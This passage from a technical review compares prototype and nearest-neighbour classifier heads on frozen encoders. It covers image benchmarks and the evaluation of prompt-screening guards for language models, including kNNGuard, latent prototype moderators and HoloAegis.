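Angelov and colleagues also found a reason to keep the encoder frozen. They used a set of bird photographs in which other researchers had painted coloured squares on the training images of three of five species. Fine-tuning the encoder on these images taught it to rely on the squares. On test images without squares, the fine-tuned network got an F1 score of 69.1% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms), while cluster averages on the frozen encoder got 80.7%. On the original photographs, the fine-tuned network was better, at 93.9% against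 90.7%. Prototypes on the fine-tuned encoder got 66.6% on the altered set, so the protection came from freezing the encoder rather than from the prototypes.

### Learning prototypes on a frozen encoder

Clustering does not use the labels to make the prototypes better at telling classes apart. Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024), in *ComFe*, train a head that does, while keeping the encoder frozen. Their head first summarises the patches of an image as five vectors, which they call component features. On bird photographs, these tend to correspond to the head, the wings and tail, the body, and two areas of background. The head then compares each component with learned class prototypes, three for each class and an equal number for background. The probability that a patch shows a given class is

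P(class | patch) = Σ_j P(class | component j) × P(component j | patch)

and the probability for the whole image is the highest value among its patches.

Training adjusts the prototypes and the small transformer network that produces the components. It needs only a label for each image, because it assumes that every image contains its labelled class and some background. The user sees the image divided into components, the prototype that each component matches, and a heat map of the areas that support the label. The system displays each prototype as the closest component from the training images.

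The comparison below uses small and large versions of DINOv2. The figures for the linear heads are those that DINOv2's developers published.

| Dataset | Linear, small | ComFe, small | Linear, large | ComFe, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.1% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 88.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| Cars | 81.6% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| Aircraft | 74.0% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
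| Pets | 95.1% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 95.9% |

ComFe did better on ImageNet, cars and aircraft, and slightly worse on birds and pets. Its head has 8 million trained parameters on the small encoder and 57 million on the large one, so some of the gain may come from this extra capacity rather than from using prototypes. The network that produces the components is no easier to read than the encoder, so a user can check which prototype a component matched but not how the head formed the component.

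The prototypes need checking too. On the bird dataset, most species used only one of their three prototypes, and the others ended up far from any training data. The system can still show the closest training component for an unused prototype, but that picture would give the user no information about how the decision head works. ComFe also learned a background prototype that matches birds' heads, so its explanations mark the bird's head as uninformative. On a dataset of food photographs, some random starting points led it to classify by the background instead of the food. Mannix and colleagues could see this in the heat maps, which is a point in favour of the method. A developer who looked only at accuracy on held-out images might have missed it, because accuracy was still high.

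Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, use a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors that all classes share. Training has two stages:

1. The system assigns each patch to its most similar code and moves the code towards the patches assigned to it. This stage uses no labels and leaves the encoder unchanged.
2. The system replaces the original head. For each code, the new head finds the patch that matches it best, then multiplies the strength of that match by a learned weight for each class.

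The weights cannot be negative, so a match can only add to a class's score. This avoids the "unlike a Brewer's sparrow" evidence in the ProtoPNet example. The user sees the codes that contributed most, where they matched in the image, and similar patches from the training set.

Janusz and colleagues compared this head with each network's original head. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.9% with ResNet-50, from 84.1% to 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large, and from 80.7% to 80.1% with a vision transformer. On bird photographs with the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, it fell from 88.4% to 87.6%.

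The full bird model has 3,000 codes, which is too many to read for each decision. The researchers tested how well it works with only the highest-weighted codes for each class:

| Codes kept per class | Codes unchanged | Codes tuned after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.8% | not tested |
| 50 | 85.1% | not tested |
| 10 | 67.2% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 78.2% |
| 1 | 31.3% | 42.0% |

Accuracy falls by about 20 points when the model keeps only its top ten codes, so a list of those ten would leave out much of what the full model uses. Further tuning the pruned model recovers nearly all of that loss. A developer who wants short explanations is therefore better off deploying the pruned and tuned model than deploying the full model and showing its top ten codes.

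Janusz and colleagues also propose that an operator could switch off an individual code without retraining, for example because it represents something irrelevant. Their experiments removed codes with low or zero weights, so they don't show whether switching off an important code would fix a particular mistake without causing others. Doing so could affect many classes at once, because the classes share the codebook.

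### Short lists of learned features

DINO-QPM, a method by Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), makes the final calculation very short. A small trained network turns each patch vector from a frozen DINOv2 encoder into a set of features, and the head averages each feature over the image. An optimisation step then selects 50 features and assigns five to each class. It favours features that are strongly associated with the class and different from one another. The small network then trains again with this assignment fixed. Each class score is just the sum of its five features:

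s_c = Σ_{d in the five features of c} f_d

Zimmermann and colleagues call this layer sparse because most of its weights are zero, and quantised because the rest all equal one. The user sees five heat maps for the predicted class and can compare them with those of another class. For example, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features. The remaining feature for Brewer's blackbird highlights the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart.

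With the medium-sized DINOv2 encoder, DINO-QPM labelled 88.3% of birds and 94.0% of cars correctly, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for the researchers' own linear probe. The published linear result for birds with an encoder of this size is 89.6%, so the gain on birds depends on the choice of baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that the published evaluation could draw on several layers of the encoder, while their probe used a single vector. On cars, DINO-QPM also beats the published figure of 88.2%.

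The choice of encoder affects accuracy much more than the choice between these heads. DINO-QPM's accuracy on birds fell to 86.5% with the large DINOv2 encoder, 83.4% with the small one, and 37.1% with the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor. The researchers suggest that the patch vectors of the original DINO and the large DINOv2 contain too little information about the image as a whole.

DINO-QPM has no prototypes in the sense used here. Its features are outputs of a trained network and are not tied to stored examples or labels. A user can see that the beak feature counted towards the decision, but has no example to dispute or label to correct. DINO-QPM is a more readable learned head, useful for inspecting decisions but of little help in contesting them.

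### What fewer prototypes mean for an audit

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with 12 prototypes per class, each prototype stands for about 417 images. One person could look at all 120 prototypes in an afternoon, which would be impossible with all 50,000 training images. But a mislabelled image is much harder to find, because it is averaged with hundreds of others. A mistake in a prototype is also more serious than a mistake in one stored example, because it can affect every input near that prototype.

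If the prototype is an average and the operator has kept a list of the images in its cluster, correcting a label is simple. Removing an example z from a cluster of n changes the average to

μ_new = (n μ − z) / (n − 1)

This requires no training, although rerunning the clustering might group the images differently. ComFe has no such formula for its prototypes. It learns them from many images at once, so an operator who finds a mislabelled image would normally have to retrain the head to remove that image's influence.

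Showing the nearest real example makes a learned prototype look more concrete than it is. In ProtoQuant, each code moves towards the average of its patches, which can be quite varied. For the bird dataset, Janusz and colleagues checked whether the ten patches most similar to each code showed the same part of the bird. The average score was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who sees one patch of a wing could easily conclude that the code means "wing" when many of its other matches show something else. Displaying several matches, with their distances from the prototype, would make this variety easier to notice. Separate tests are needed to show whether the matched content drives the decision.

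A class can also have many prototypes that cover only a few features. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a bird species for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes represent nearly the same wing pattern. For another species, the American goldfinch, five of the ten represent background. An auditor who looked at all ten pictures would learn about only a few features of the bird. Lin and Wright reduced the repetition by changing the network and retraining it. A developer who has to keep the encoder frozen can't do that, but could remove near-duplicates and measure accuracy again.

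Adding prototypes usually improves accuracy but gives people more to read. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) tries to avoid the extra reading in a system that looks for abnormal tissue in images from inside the gut. The system clusters patches from a frozen encoder and describes each decision with a short rule, such as "high similarity to this abnormal prototype and low similarity to this normal one". Going from 5 to 15 prototypes per class raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 without making the rules longer, because each rule lists only the strongest conditions. The score adds up evidence from every prototype, so a doctor could see the main reasons for a decision but could not recalculate it from the rule alone. In the main comparison on capsule-camera images, using an encoder trained on images of the gut, the system scored 0.80 and a linear probe scored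 0.83.

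## Example-based heads that screen language model inputs

Companies that run chatbots often check each prompt before the language model answers it. They usually do this with a guard model, a second language model fine-tuned to label prompts as acceptable or unacceptable. An example-based head can do the same job using the chatbot model's internal vectors. The chatbot model serves as the frozen encoder, and the new head decides only whether to let a prompt through. The model's original head still chooses the words of any answer, so its text output does not change.

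An example-based head can screen prompts because many models separate acceptable from unacceptable prompts internally, even when they answer the unacceptable ones. Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, found that Mistral-7B gave unsafe responses to about half of a set of harmful prompts. When they asked the same model to classify the prompts, it flagged 84% of them, while Llama Guard, an established guard model, flagged 56%. A small network that read only the vector of the prompt's last token flagged 87%, and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary exam questions. The last token is useful here because its vector can draw on all the text before it.

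### How kNNGuard reaches a decision

In July 2026, Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, presented a screen with a case library of only 100 prompts, 50 to allow and 50 to reject. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the steps:

1. The operator places an instruction before each library prompt, telling the language model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic, and runs the text through the model.
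2. The system stores the last token's vector at nine evenly spaced layers.
3. It rescales every entry using the library's mean and standard deviation, then scales each vector to length one.
4. A new prompt goes through the same process. At each layer, the 13 library prompts at the smallest cosine distance vote, each with weight 1/d.
5. The system averages the nine layer scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two halves of the library well.
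6. It repeats the vote with vectors from a small sentence encoder, a separate network that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and combines the two results.

The score at layer ℓ is the share of the voting weight that falls on rejected prompts. For example, eight rejected neighbours at distance 0.5 and five allowed ones at 0.4 give 16 / 28.5, or 0.56. The layer weights α_ℓ come from the library alone:

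J_ℓ = ‖μ_1 − μ_0‖² / (V_0 + V_1)

α_ℓ = exp(J_ℓ) / Σ_m exp(J_m)

Here μ_0 and μ_1 are the average rescaled vectors of the allowed and rejected prompts, and V_0 and V_1 are the average squared distances of each group's vectors from its own average. J is large when the groups are far apart and each group is compact.

To combine the two branches, the system treats a score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence. If the confidences differ by more than 0.1, the system uses only the score with higher confidence. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. For example, if the language model's layers give a score of 0.56, a sentence-encoder score of 0.30 would replace it, while a score of 0.40 would produce a blend of 0.46. The operator chooses the threshold above which the system rejects a prompt.

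A person could read the whole library in an hour, but a single decision is harder to follow. It can involve ten lists of 13 neighbours, for a total of 130 votes from 100 prompts, and the same prompt may appear in several lists with different weights. A reviewer also needs the layer weights and a record of which branch produced the decision. Correcting one label also changes the layer weights, which can slightly alter the scores of prompts that have little in common with the corrected one.

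### Reported results for kNNGuard

The published comparison comes from *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary by Mindgard, the security company that carried out the research with Lancaster University. It covers six domains: code instructions, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, and two kinds of prompt written to get around a model's instructions. The error column shows the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

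| Screen | Average F1 | Combined error | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 454.6 ms |

The last row covers only the domains relevant to a safety guard, so it is not directly comparable with the first. kNNGuard scored 99.1% and 99.3% on the two coding domains and 95.3% on medical prompts. If 87.4% is a simple average, the other three domains averaged about 77%. Much of kNNGuard's lead over the safety guard may therefore come from recognising topics, which is an easier task.

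Adapting the screen to a new policy is quick. Mindgard reports that building the 100-prompt library took 7.95 seconds. Building one with 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same language model took 6.97 hours.

### Screening with class averages

The Latent Prototype Moderator, which Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?*, introduced a year earlier, uses the average vectors of safe and unsafe prompts as prototypes. It measures closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the vectors spread in each direction:

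D_c(z) = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose each prompt has a vector of two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 within each class. The safe average is (0, 0), the unsafe average is (3, 3), and a new prompt is at (0.5, 4). The new prompt is closer to the unsafe average in straight-line distance (2.7, versus 4.0 to the safe average), but closer to the safe average in Mahalanobis distance (0.9, versus 2.5 to the unsafe average), because a difference of 4 in the second number is less than one standard deviation.

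A later version, described in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2026), combines distances from several layers. It learns a weight for each layer, under a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the two changes separately on four models and averaged F1 over eight sets of prompts:

| Distance and layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
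|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line, last layer | 77.2% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 75.0% |
| Straight-line, several layers | 83.7% | 80.4% | 85.7% | 79.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 86.3% | 84.2% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 88.3% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 86.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the distance measure. An engineer who prefers a simple screen could use one layer and lose 0.6 to 3.4 points.

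The researchers also measured the effect on a working system that refused every flagged prompt. With Llama 8B, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 36.2% to 15.5%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.5% to 5.9%. With Mistral 7B, harmful answers fell from 78.3% to 15.9%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%.

These results depend on how developers trained the underlying model. Llama and Mistral scored about ten points lower without instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually to refuse harmful ones. The screen wrongly flagged 51% of ordinary exam questions with DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, but none with the instruction-trained Llama 8B. A developer therefore needs to retest the screen on harmless prompts for each new underlying model.

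This head gives an overseer less to inspect than kNNGuard does, because its prototypes are averages. If both classes share a covariance matrix, the one-layer head is also mathematically a linear head, like a head based on plain class averages.

### HoloAegis against trained guards

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, do not read the answering model's vectors at all. They use a separate frozen sentence encoder, so an operator could put the screen in front of a model whose internals are closed. They cluster safe and unsafe training texts separately and keep up to 300 cluster centres for each class. The head compares a new prompt with the ten nearest centres on each side. With d for cosine distance and τ = 0.05, its score is

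τ log( Σ_{10 safe} exp(−d/τ) / Σ_{10 unsafe} exp(−d/τ) )

The two sums are distance-weighted votes, and a positive score means the safe side wins. Since each side has ten votes, a class cannot win just by having more examples near the prompt.

The researchers compared this head with two trained guards on identical test prompts. ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot, HarmBench tests harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The figures are AUROC:

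| Test set | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma (2B) | WildGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |
| XSTest | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |

HoloAegis ties with WildGuard on ToxicChat, beats it on HarmBench and does much worse on XSTest. The XSTest gap may arise because the encoder places texts with similar wording close together even when one is harmless in context. ShieldGemma scores very low on HarmBench partly because its policy is narrower and does not cover harms such as copyright infringement and phishing.

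HoloAegis had an advantage in this comparison because its cluster centres come from each benchmark's own labelled training data, while the guards received no such examples. The HarmBench result is therefore weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar prompts, although an operator with its own labelled examples would have the same advantage. On XSTest, HoloAegis lost despite this advantage. Its performance also varied with how similar the prompts in a category were. On another dataset, its AUROC was 0.960 for sexual content and 0.798 for illegal acts, a category that merges five different kinds of request.

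One possible remedy is to send uncertain prompts to a trained guard. When Li and colleagues did this with WildGuard, the XSTest score rose to 0.94, but 96% of the prompts went to the guard, eliminating most of the saving. On HarmBench, the same rule lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.84 because it sent prompts to the weaker of the two screens. Li and colleagues recommend choosing which screen to trust for each type of prompt.

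These figures come from the second version of the paper, dated September 2026. For that version, Li and colleagues reran their experiments and replaced a table whose numbers had no traceable records. The XSTest and HarmBench test sets are small, with 225 and 320 prompts.

### Long prompts

An example-based head can screen long prompts poorly when its library contains only short ones. In a November 2026 audit, Ronchetti tested kNNGuard with two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, using library prompts of at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. On Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts labelled for harmful content, the language-model branch had an average AUROC of 0.742 for short prompts, 0.682 for prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, and 0.554 for longer ones, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

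The first of three causes was that a last-token vector changes systematically with the amount of text before it, so a long, harmless prompt can lie far from the library's harmless prompts. In a second benchmark, on whether an answer agrees with a passage, Ronchetti compared the average vector of acceptable inputs in the library with that of acceptable test inputs. With Qwen, the cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.840 for short inputs and 0.255 for long ones.

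The second cause is dilution. A single vector has to represent thousands of tokens, so one harmful sentence may barely change it. The third cause is that the sentence encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. This limit had little effect on Aegis, where harmful material usually ran through the whole prompt. In the second benchmark, the answer came after the passage, so the encoder didn't reach it in any of the long inputs.

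Ronchetti then tried several changes, none of which required training. The results below are AUROC for Aegis prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models:

| Set-up | Language-model branch | Sentence encoder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short library | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One library of mixed lengths | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate short and long libraries | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
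| Separate libraries, encoder that reads the full text | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| The same, with window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

With separate libraries, the system counts a prompt's tokens and uses the long library if there are more than 256. This leaves decisions on short prompts unchanged, while the mixed library made them slightly worse. Window pooling addresses dilution by scoring the language model's vector at every 256th token against the library and averaging the two highest scores. The model already computes these vectors when processing the prompt, so it does not need to run again. A reviewer could also use the scores to see roughly where the prompt becomes suspicious.

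The sentence encoder did better than the language model's own vectors in every row. With a length-matched library, its vote alone scored 0.894, compared with 0.828 for the language model's best result. An operator may therefore gain little from reading the larger model's internals to recognise harmful topics. However, this encoder would miss anything harmful that begins after the first 256 tokens.

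The second benchmark showed the opposite pattern. The sentence encoder performed close to chance at every length, while the language-model branch scored 0.994 on short inputs. That branch scored only 0.556 on long inputs, and the best of the changes raised the long-input score only to 0.607. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the short library came from one source dataset and the long inputs included material from others.

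### Decision thresholds after a model update

Developers replace language models often, and a threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this with linear probes. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the probe and threshold unchanged.

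In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. In one other case, the screen became too permissive, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have concluded that the screen still worked. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts can cross the threshold.

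Shire and Kim fixed this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they tested the fix, the false-positive rate on other prompts returned to within about 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst case above, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

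When the model changes, an operator using a neighbour vote has to run the library through the new model, because the two models' vectors are not comparable, and then reset the threshold. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) show in *SALLIE* that rebuilding the library is not enough. Their screen averages neighbour votes over a range of layers and uses a library of about 65,000 text and image prompts. They rebuilt the library on a model that they had not used to choose the screen's settings. With the threshold from the earlier models, F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Resetting only the threshold raised F1 to 0.79 on text and 0.98 on images.

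### Linear probes on the same vectors

The main alternative to an example-based screen is a linear probe on the same vectors, which has many of the same practical advantages over a guard model. An operator could fit a probe to kNNGuard's 100 stored prompts, adding very little to the eight seconds needed to produce the vectors. The two heads also differ little in the resources they need to run. With 2,560 numbers per vector, kNNGuard's stored vectors from nine layers take up about 9 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the language model.

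Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared their multi-layer class averages with two earlier classifiers of internal vectors. On each of the four models, the averages scored 0.8 to 3.2 F1 points higher than the better of the two. This suggests that simple prototypes can compete with trained classifiers of the same vectors, but it is weak evidence about how accurate a vote among 100 individual prompts would be.

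Good results from such small libraries may also depend on easy benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that on several public safety datasets a linear probe came close to its best performance with only 32 labelled examples, because the wording alone often reveals the label. They built harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a harmful question about printing banknotes and a harmless one about printing stage money.

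On the harder datasets, probes needed many more labels. For a probe that reads every layer of a Qwen2.5 model to judge whether statements are true, Wu and Wei fitted this formula for the error, defined as 1 − AUROC:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.53 with 100 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. The constants differ between tasks, and linear probes on the last token approach their best performance with fewer labels. Wu and Wei did not test neighbour votes. Even so, 100 examples may not be enough for an operator whose policy depends on fine distinctions, even if they were enough on a public benchmark.

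Linear probes also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that their success in detecting malicious prompts does not generalise. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested them on datasets excluded entirely from training and found a weighted accuracy of about 82%, with large differences between datasets. Results depended heavily on which token the probe read. The last token of the user's message gave 43% on HarmBench and 71% on a set of email attacks, while the final token before the model's reply gave 65% and 29% respectively. A neighbour vote on last-token vectors involves the same choice, so its operator should test both positions.

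Long inputs are a problem for trained probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes struggled when inputs were much longer than those in training. New probe designs helped with length, but good results across other changes in the input also required varied training data. Google already uses trained probes informed by these findings to detect misuse of Gemini.

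A neighbour vote and a linear probe can use the same vectors from a single run of the model, so an operator needs little extra computation to compare them on the prompts a service actually receives.

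## How much capability survives the swap

A fair test of a head swap changes only the head, keeping the same frozen encoder, labelled examples and test cases. In tests close to this standard on ImageNet photographs, neighbour votes scored from 1.6 points above to 6.1 points below a linear head with most encoders. They fell much further behind with encoders that do not group images by class. In language models, adding a neighbour vote improves prediction of text that resembles the library, but it usually makes reasoning slightly worse.

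### Keeping everything but the head the same

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) compared many classifiers of medical images. On images of unstained white blood cells, a prototype network called ProtoViT scored 77.7% and a linear probe scored 62.5%. This gap could easily mislead, because the researchers trained all 85.7 million encoder weights for ProtoViT but froze the encoder for the probe. Two other prototype heads on the frozen encoder scored 67.7% and 68.9%. More than half of ProtoViT's 15-point lead therefore probably comes from training the encoder, which a head swap rules out.

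The labelled data can skew the comparison in the same way. If a neighbour vote with a billion stored images beats a linear head trained on a million, the extra images may explain the difference. Near-duplicates shared by the library and the test set, like those in the first forest-trail test, also inflate a neighbour vote's score.

Detecting a small difference in accuracy also requires a large test set. When accuracy is near 85%, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points with 50,000 test images and 0.5 percentage points with 5,000. The small difference in the forest-trail study is therefore best read as a tie.

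### The visual memory study

Geirhos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested neighbour votes on ImageNet, with the large version of DINOv2 as the frozen encoder and the 1.28 million training images as the library. The single nearest neighbour gave the right label for 81.1% of the 50,000 test images, and the best vote reached 83.6%. A linear probe reaches 86.3%, so the best vote makes about a fifth more mistakes than the probe (16.4% against 13.7%).

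Part of this gap may come from the encoder features used rather than from the head. The 86.3% comes from an evaluation by DINOv2's developers that, as Zimmermann and colleagues noted, could draw on several layers of the encoder, while the vote used only the final image vector.

For nearly 98% of test images, the search found at least one neighbour with the correct label among the nearest 100, so most of the loss arises when the head combines the votes. With 100 neighbours, an equal vote scored 81.4% and the rank-weighted vote 83.3%.

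The researchers then tried five other test sets with the same categories. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs, and ImageNet-ReaL gives the original test images improved labels.

| Test set | Linear probe | Vote, ImageNet library | Vote, billion-image library |
|---|---|---|---|
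| ImageNet-A | 71.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.3% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 78.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.2% |

With the ImageNet library, the vote scored about 12 points below the linear probe on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R but 2 points above it on sketches. There is no obvious pattern here, since ImageNet-R also contains drawings. Geirhos and colleagues show several ImageNet-A errors where the neighbours look sensible and the official label looks doubtful. But bad labels can't explain the whole loss, because the linear probe was scored against the same labels. A developer who measured only the 2.7-point loss on ordinary photographs would have badly underestimated the loss on difficult ones.

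The comparison in the last column is uneven. The vote's library there adds images from JFT, a large Google collection, with labels from a much bigger classifier called ViT-22B. The linear probe had neither the extra images nor the bigger classifier's labels. Even with these additions, the vote beat the probe only on sketches.

### Adding, deleting and down-weighting examples

In exchange for the lost accuracy, an operator can add categories with little effect on the existing ones. In the same study, adding the 64 new categories described earlier changed accuracy on the original thousand by at most 0.04 points. A linear head would have needed new outputs and more training to add them.

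Another experiment simulated the discovery of a new species, using a library with 50 images of each of 9,999 animal and plant species. With no images of the new species in the library, the system placed it in the right genus (a group of closely related species) 35.2% of the time. Adding five to ten images made the system substantially better at naming the species. A bank that discovers a new type of fraud has a similar problem, because it has only a few examples and urgently needs to recognise more.

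Deleting an image from the library removes its vote immediately, but the image may still influence how the encoder represents new inputs if it was in the encoder's training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest training the encoder on data that nobody is likely to withdraw and keeping sensitive examples only in the library.

An operator can also reduce the influence of examples that often mislead. The researchers classified every training image using the rest of the library, with 100 neighbours each, and counted how many wrong decisions each stored image had contributed to. They then tried two remedies. The first removed the 26,257 images that had contributed to at least 128 wrong decisions, about 2% of the library. The second kept every image but multiplied its vote by

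γ = 1.75 / (1 + ν)

where ν is its number of wrong decisions. An image with no wrong decisions keeps its full vote. One wrong decision reduces the vote to 88% of its normal weight, ten reduce it to 16%, and a hundred to 2%.

Removing images raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%, and down-weighting them instead raised it to 84.1%. The researchers picked the best k for each method on the test images themselves, so all three figures are slightly too high. In one of their examples, the five nearest images all looked reasonable but had four different labels. Down-weighting the first two, which had contributed to wrong answers before, corrected the answer. The record of a decision would have to include these weights too.

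A larger library helps, but slowly. For the large DINOv2 encoder, with JFT images in the library, the researchers fitted a curve that is equivalent to

E = 117.6 × (log₁₀ N)^(−0.943)

where N is the number of stored images and E is the percentage of wrong answers. The curve gives an error rate of 41.7% for a thousand images, 21.7% for a million and 14.8% for a billion. By this estimate, even a billion machine-labelled images would leave the vote slightly behind a linear probe trained on ImageNet alone. A better encoder is a more efficient way to gain accuracy. The large DINOv2 encoder needed only about 70,000 stored images to match the small one with all 1.28 million.

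### Letting a second model read the neighbours

Geirhos and colleagues got their highest ImageNet score by replacing the vote with another model. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older general-purpose Google model, the test image along with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels, and asked for the correct label. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, above both the vote and the linear probe. Without the neighbours, Gemini scored only 69.6%.

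This arrangement brings back the problem the swap was meant to solve. Gemini may follow the majority of the labels, rely on the one picture that looks closest, or ignore the examples and use what it learned in training, so an overseer can read the 50 examples but can't calculate the answer from them. They would have to rerun the model to see whether deleting an example changes the answer, whereas they could calculate the effect on a weighted vote beforehand. The network that makes the decision is also far larger than the linear head it replaces. A developer who wants to keep decisions traceable could let the vote decide and use the second model only to flag disagreements for a person to review.

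### Why the loss depends on the encoder

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, compared the two kinds of head on 11 frozen encoders. They also tried a mixture that averages the two heads' probabilities, with a weight chosen by tuning. These are ImageNet results for seven of the encoders:

| Encoder | Trained with | Neighbour vote | Linear head | Mixture |
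|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 77.3% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 80.3% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Swin-T | ImageNet labels | 80.1% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 72.7% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| ViT-B (MoCo v3) | no labels | 72.2% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| Swin-T (MoBY) | no labels | 68.9% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50 (SwAV) | no labels | 68.5% | 74.6% | 76.1% |

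The vote did better relative to the linear head when the encoder was trained with ImageNet labels, and this held for all three network designs. Such training pulls images of the same class together, which a neighbour vote relies on. With the seven encoders trained without labels, the vote scored 4.1 to 6.1 points below the linear head. A company replacing the head of its own classifier will usually have an encoder trained on the classes it wants to recognise, so the first four rows are the better guide. The vote's lead in the first two rows is modest, and the linear figures there may come from earlier work, whose results differed from the researchers' own by up to a point.

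The mixture, which is only a partial swap, beat the linear head on all 11 encoders, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The stored examples evidently contain some information that the linear head doesn't capture.

How an engineer summarises the encoder's output can matter more than the choice of head. ResNet-50 produces a grid of vectors for each image, and Jia and colleagues tried several ways to combine the grid into one vector for a neighbour vote on bird photographs. Taking each entry's highest value across the grid gave 63.7% accuracy, while taking its average gave 55.1%.

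Encoders trained without labels can also suit a nearest-neighbour vote. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of encoder on ImageNet images without labels. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the vote scored 82.2% and a linear probe 83.4%. With a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, the vote scored 31.4% and the probe 60.3%. The probes also read averaged patch vectors, but this difference in inputs is unlikely to explain the masked autoencoder's 29-point gap.

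Suppose an encoder describes each photograph with two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second depends on the background and ranges from 0 to 10. A linear head can give the background a weight of zero and make no mistakes. Now suppose the library has a cat at (1, 2) and a dog at (−1, 7). A new photograph of a cat at (1, 7) is 5 away from the stored cat and 2 away from the dog, so its nearest neighbour is the dog. This happens because distance counts every number in the vector, including those unrelated to the label. An encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels is likely to record backgrounds, textures and lighting in detail.

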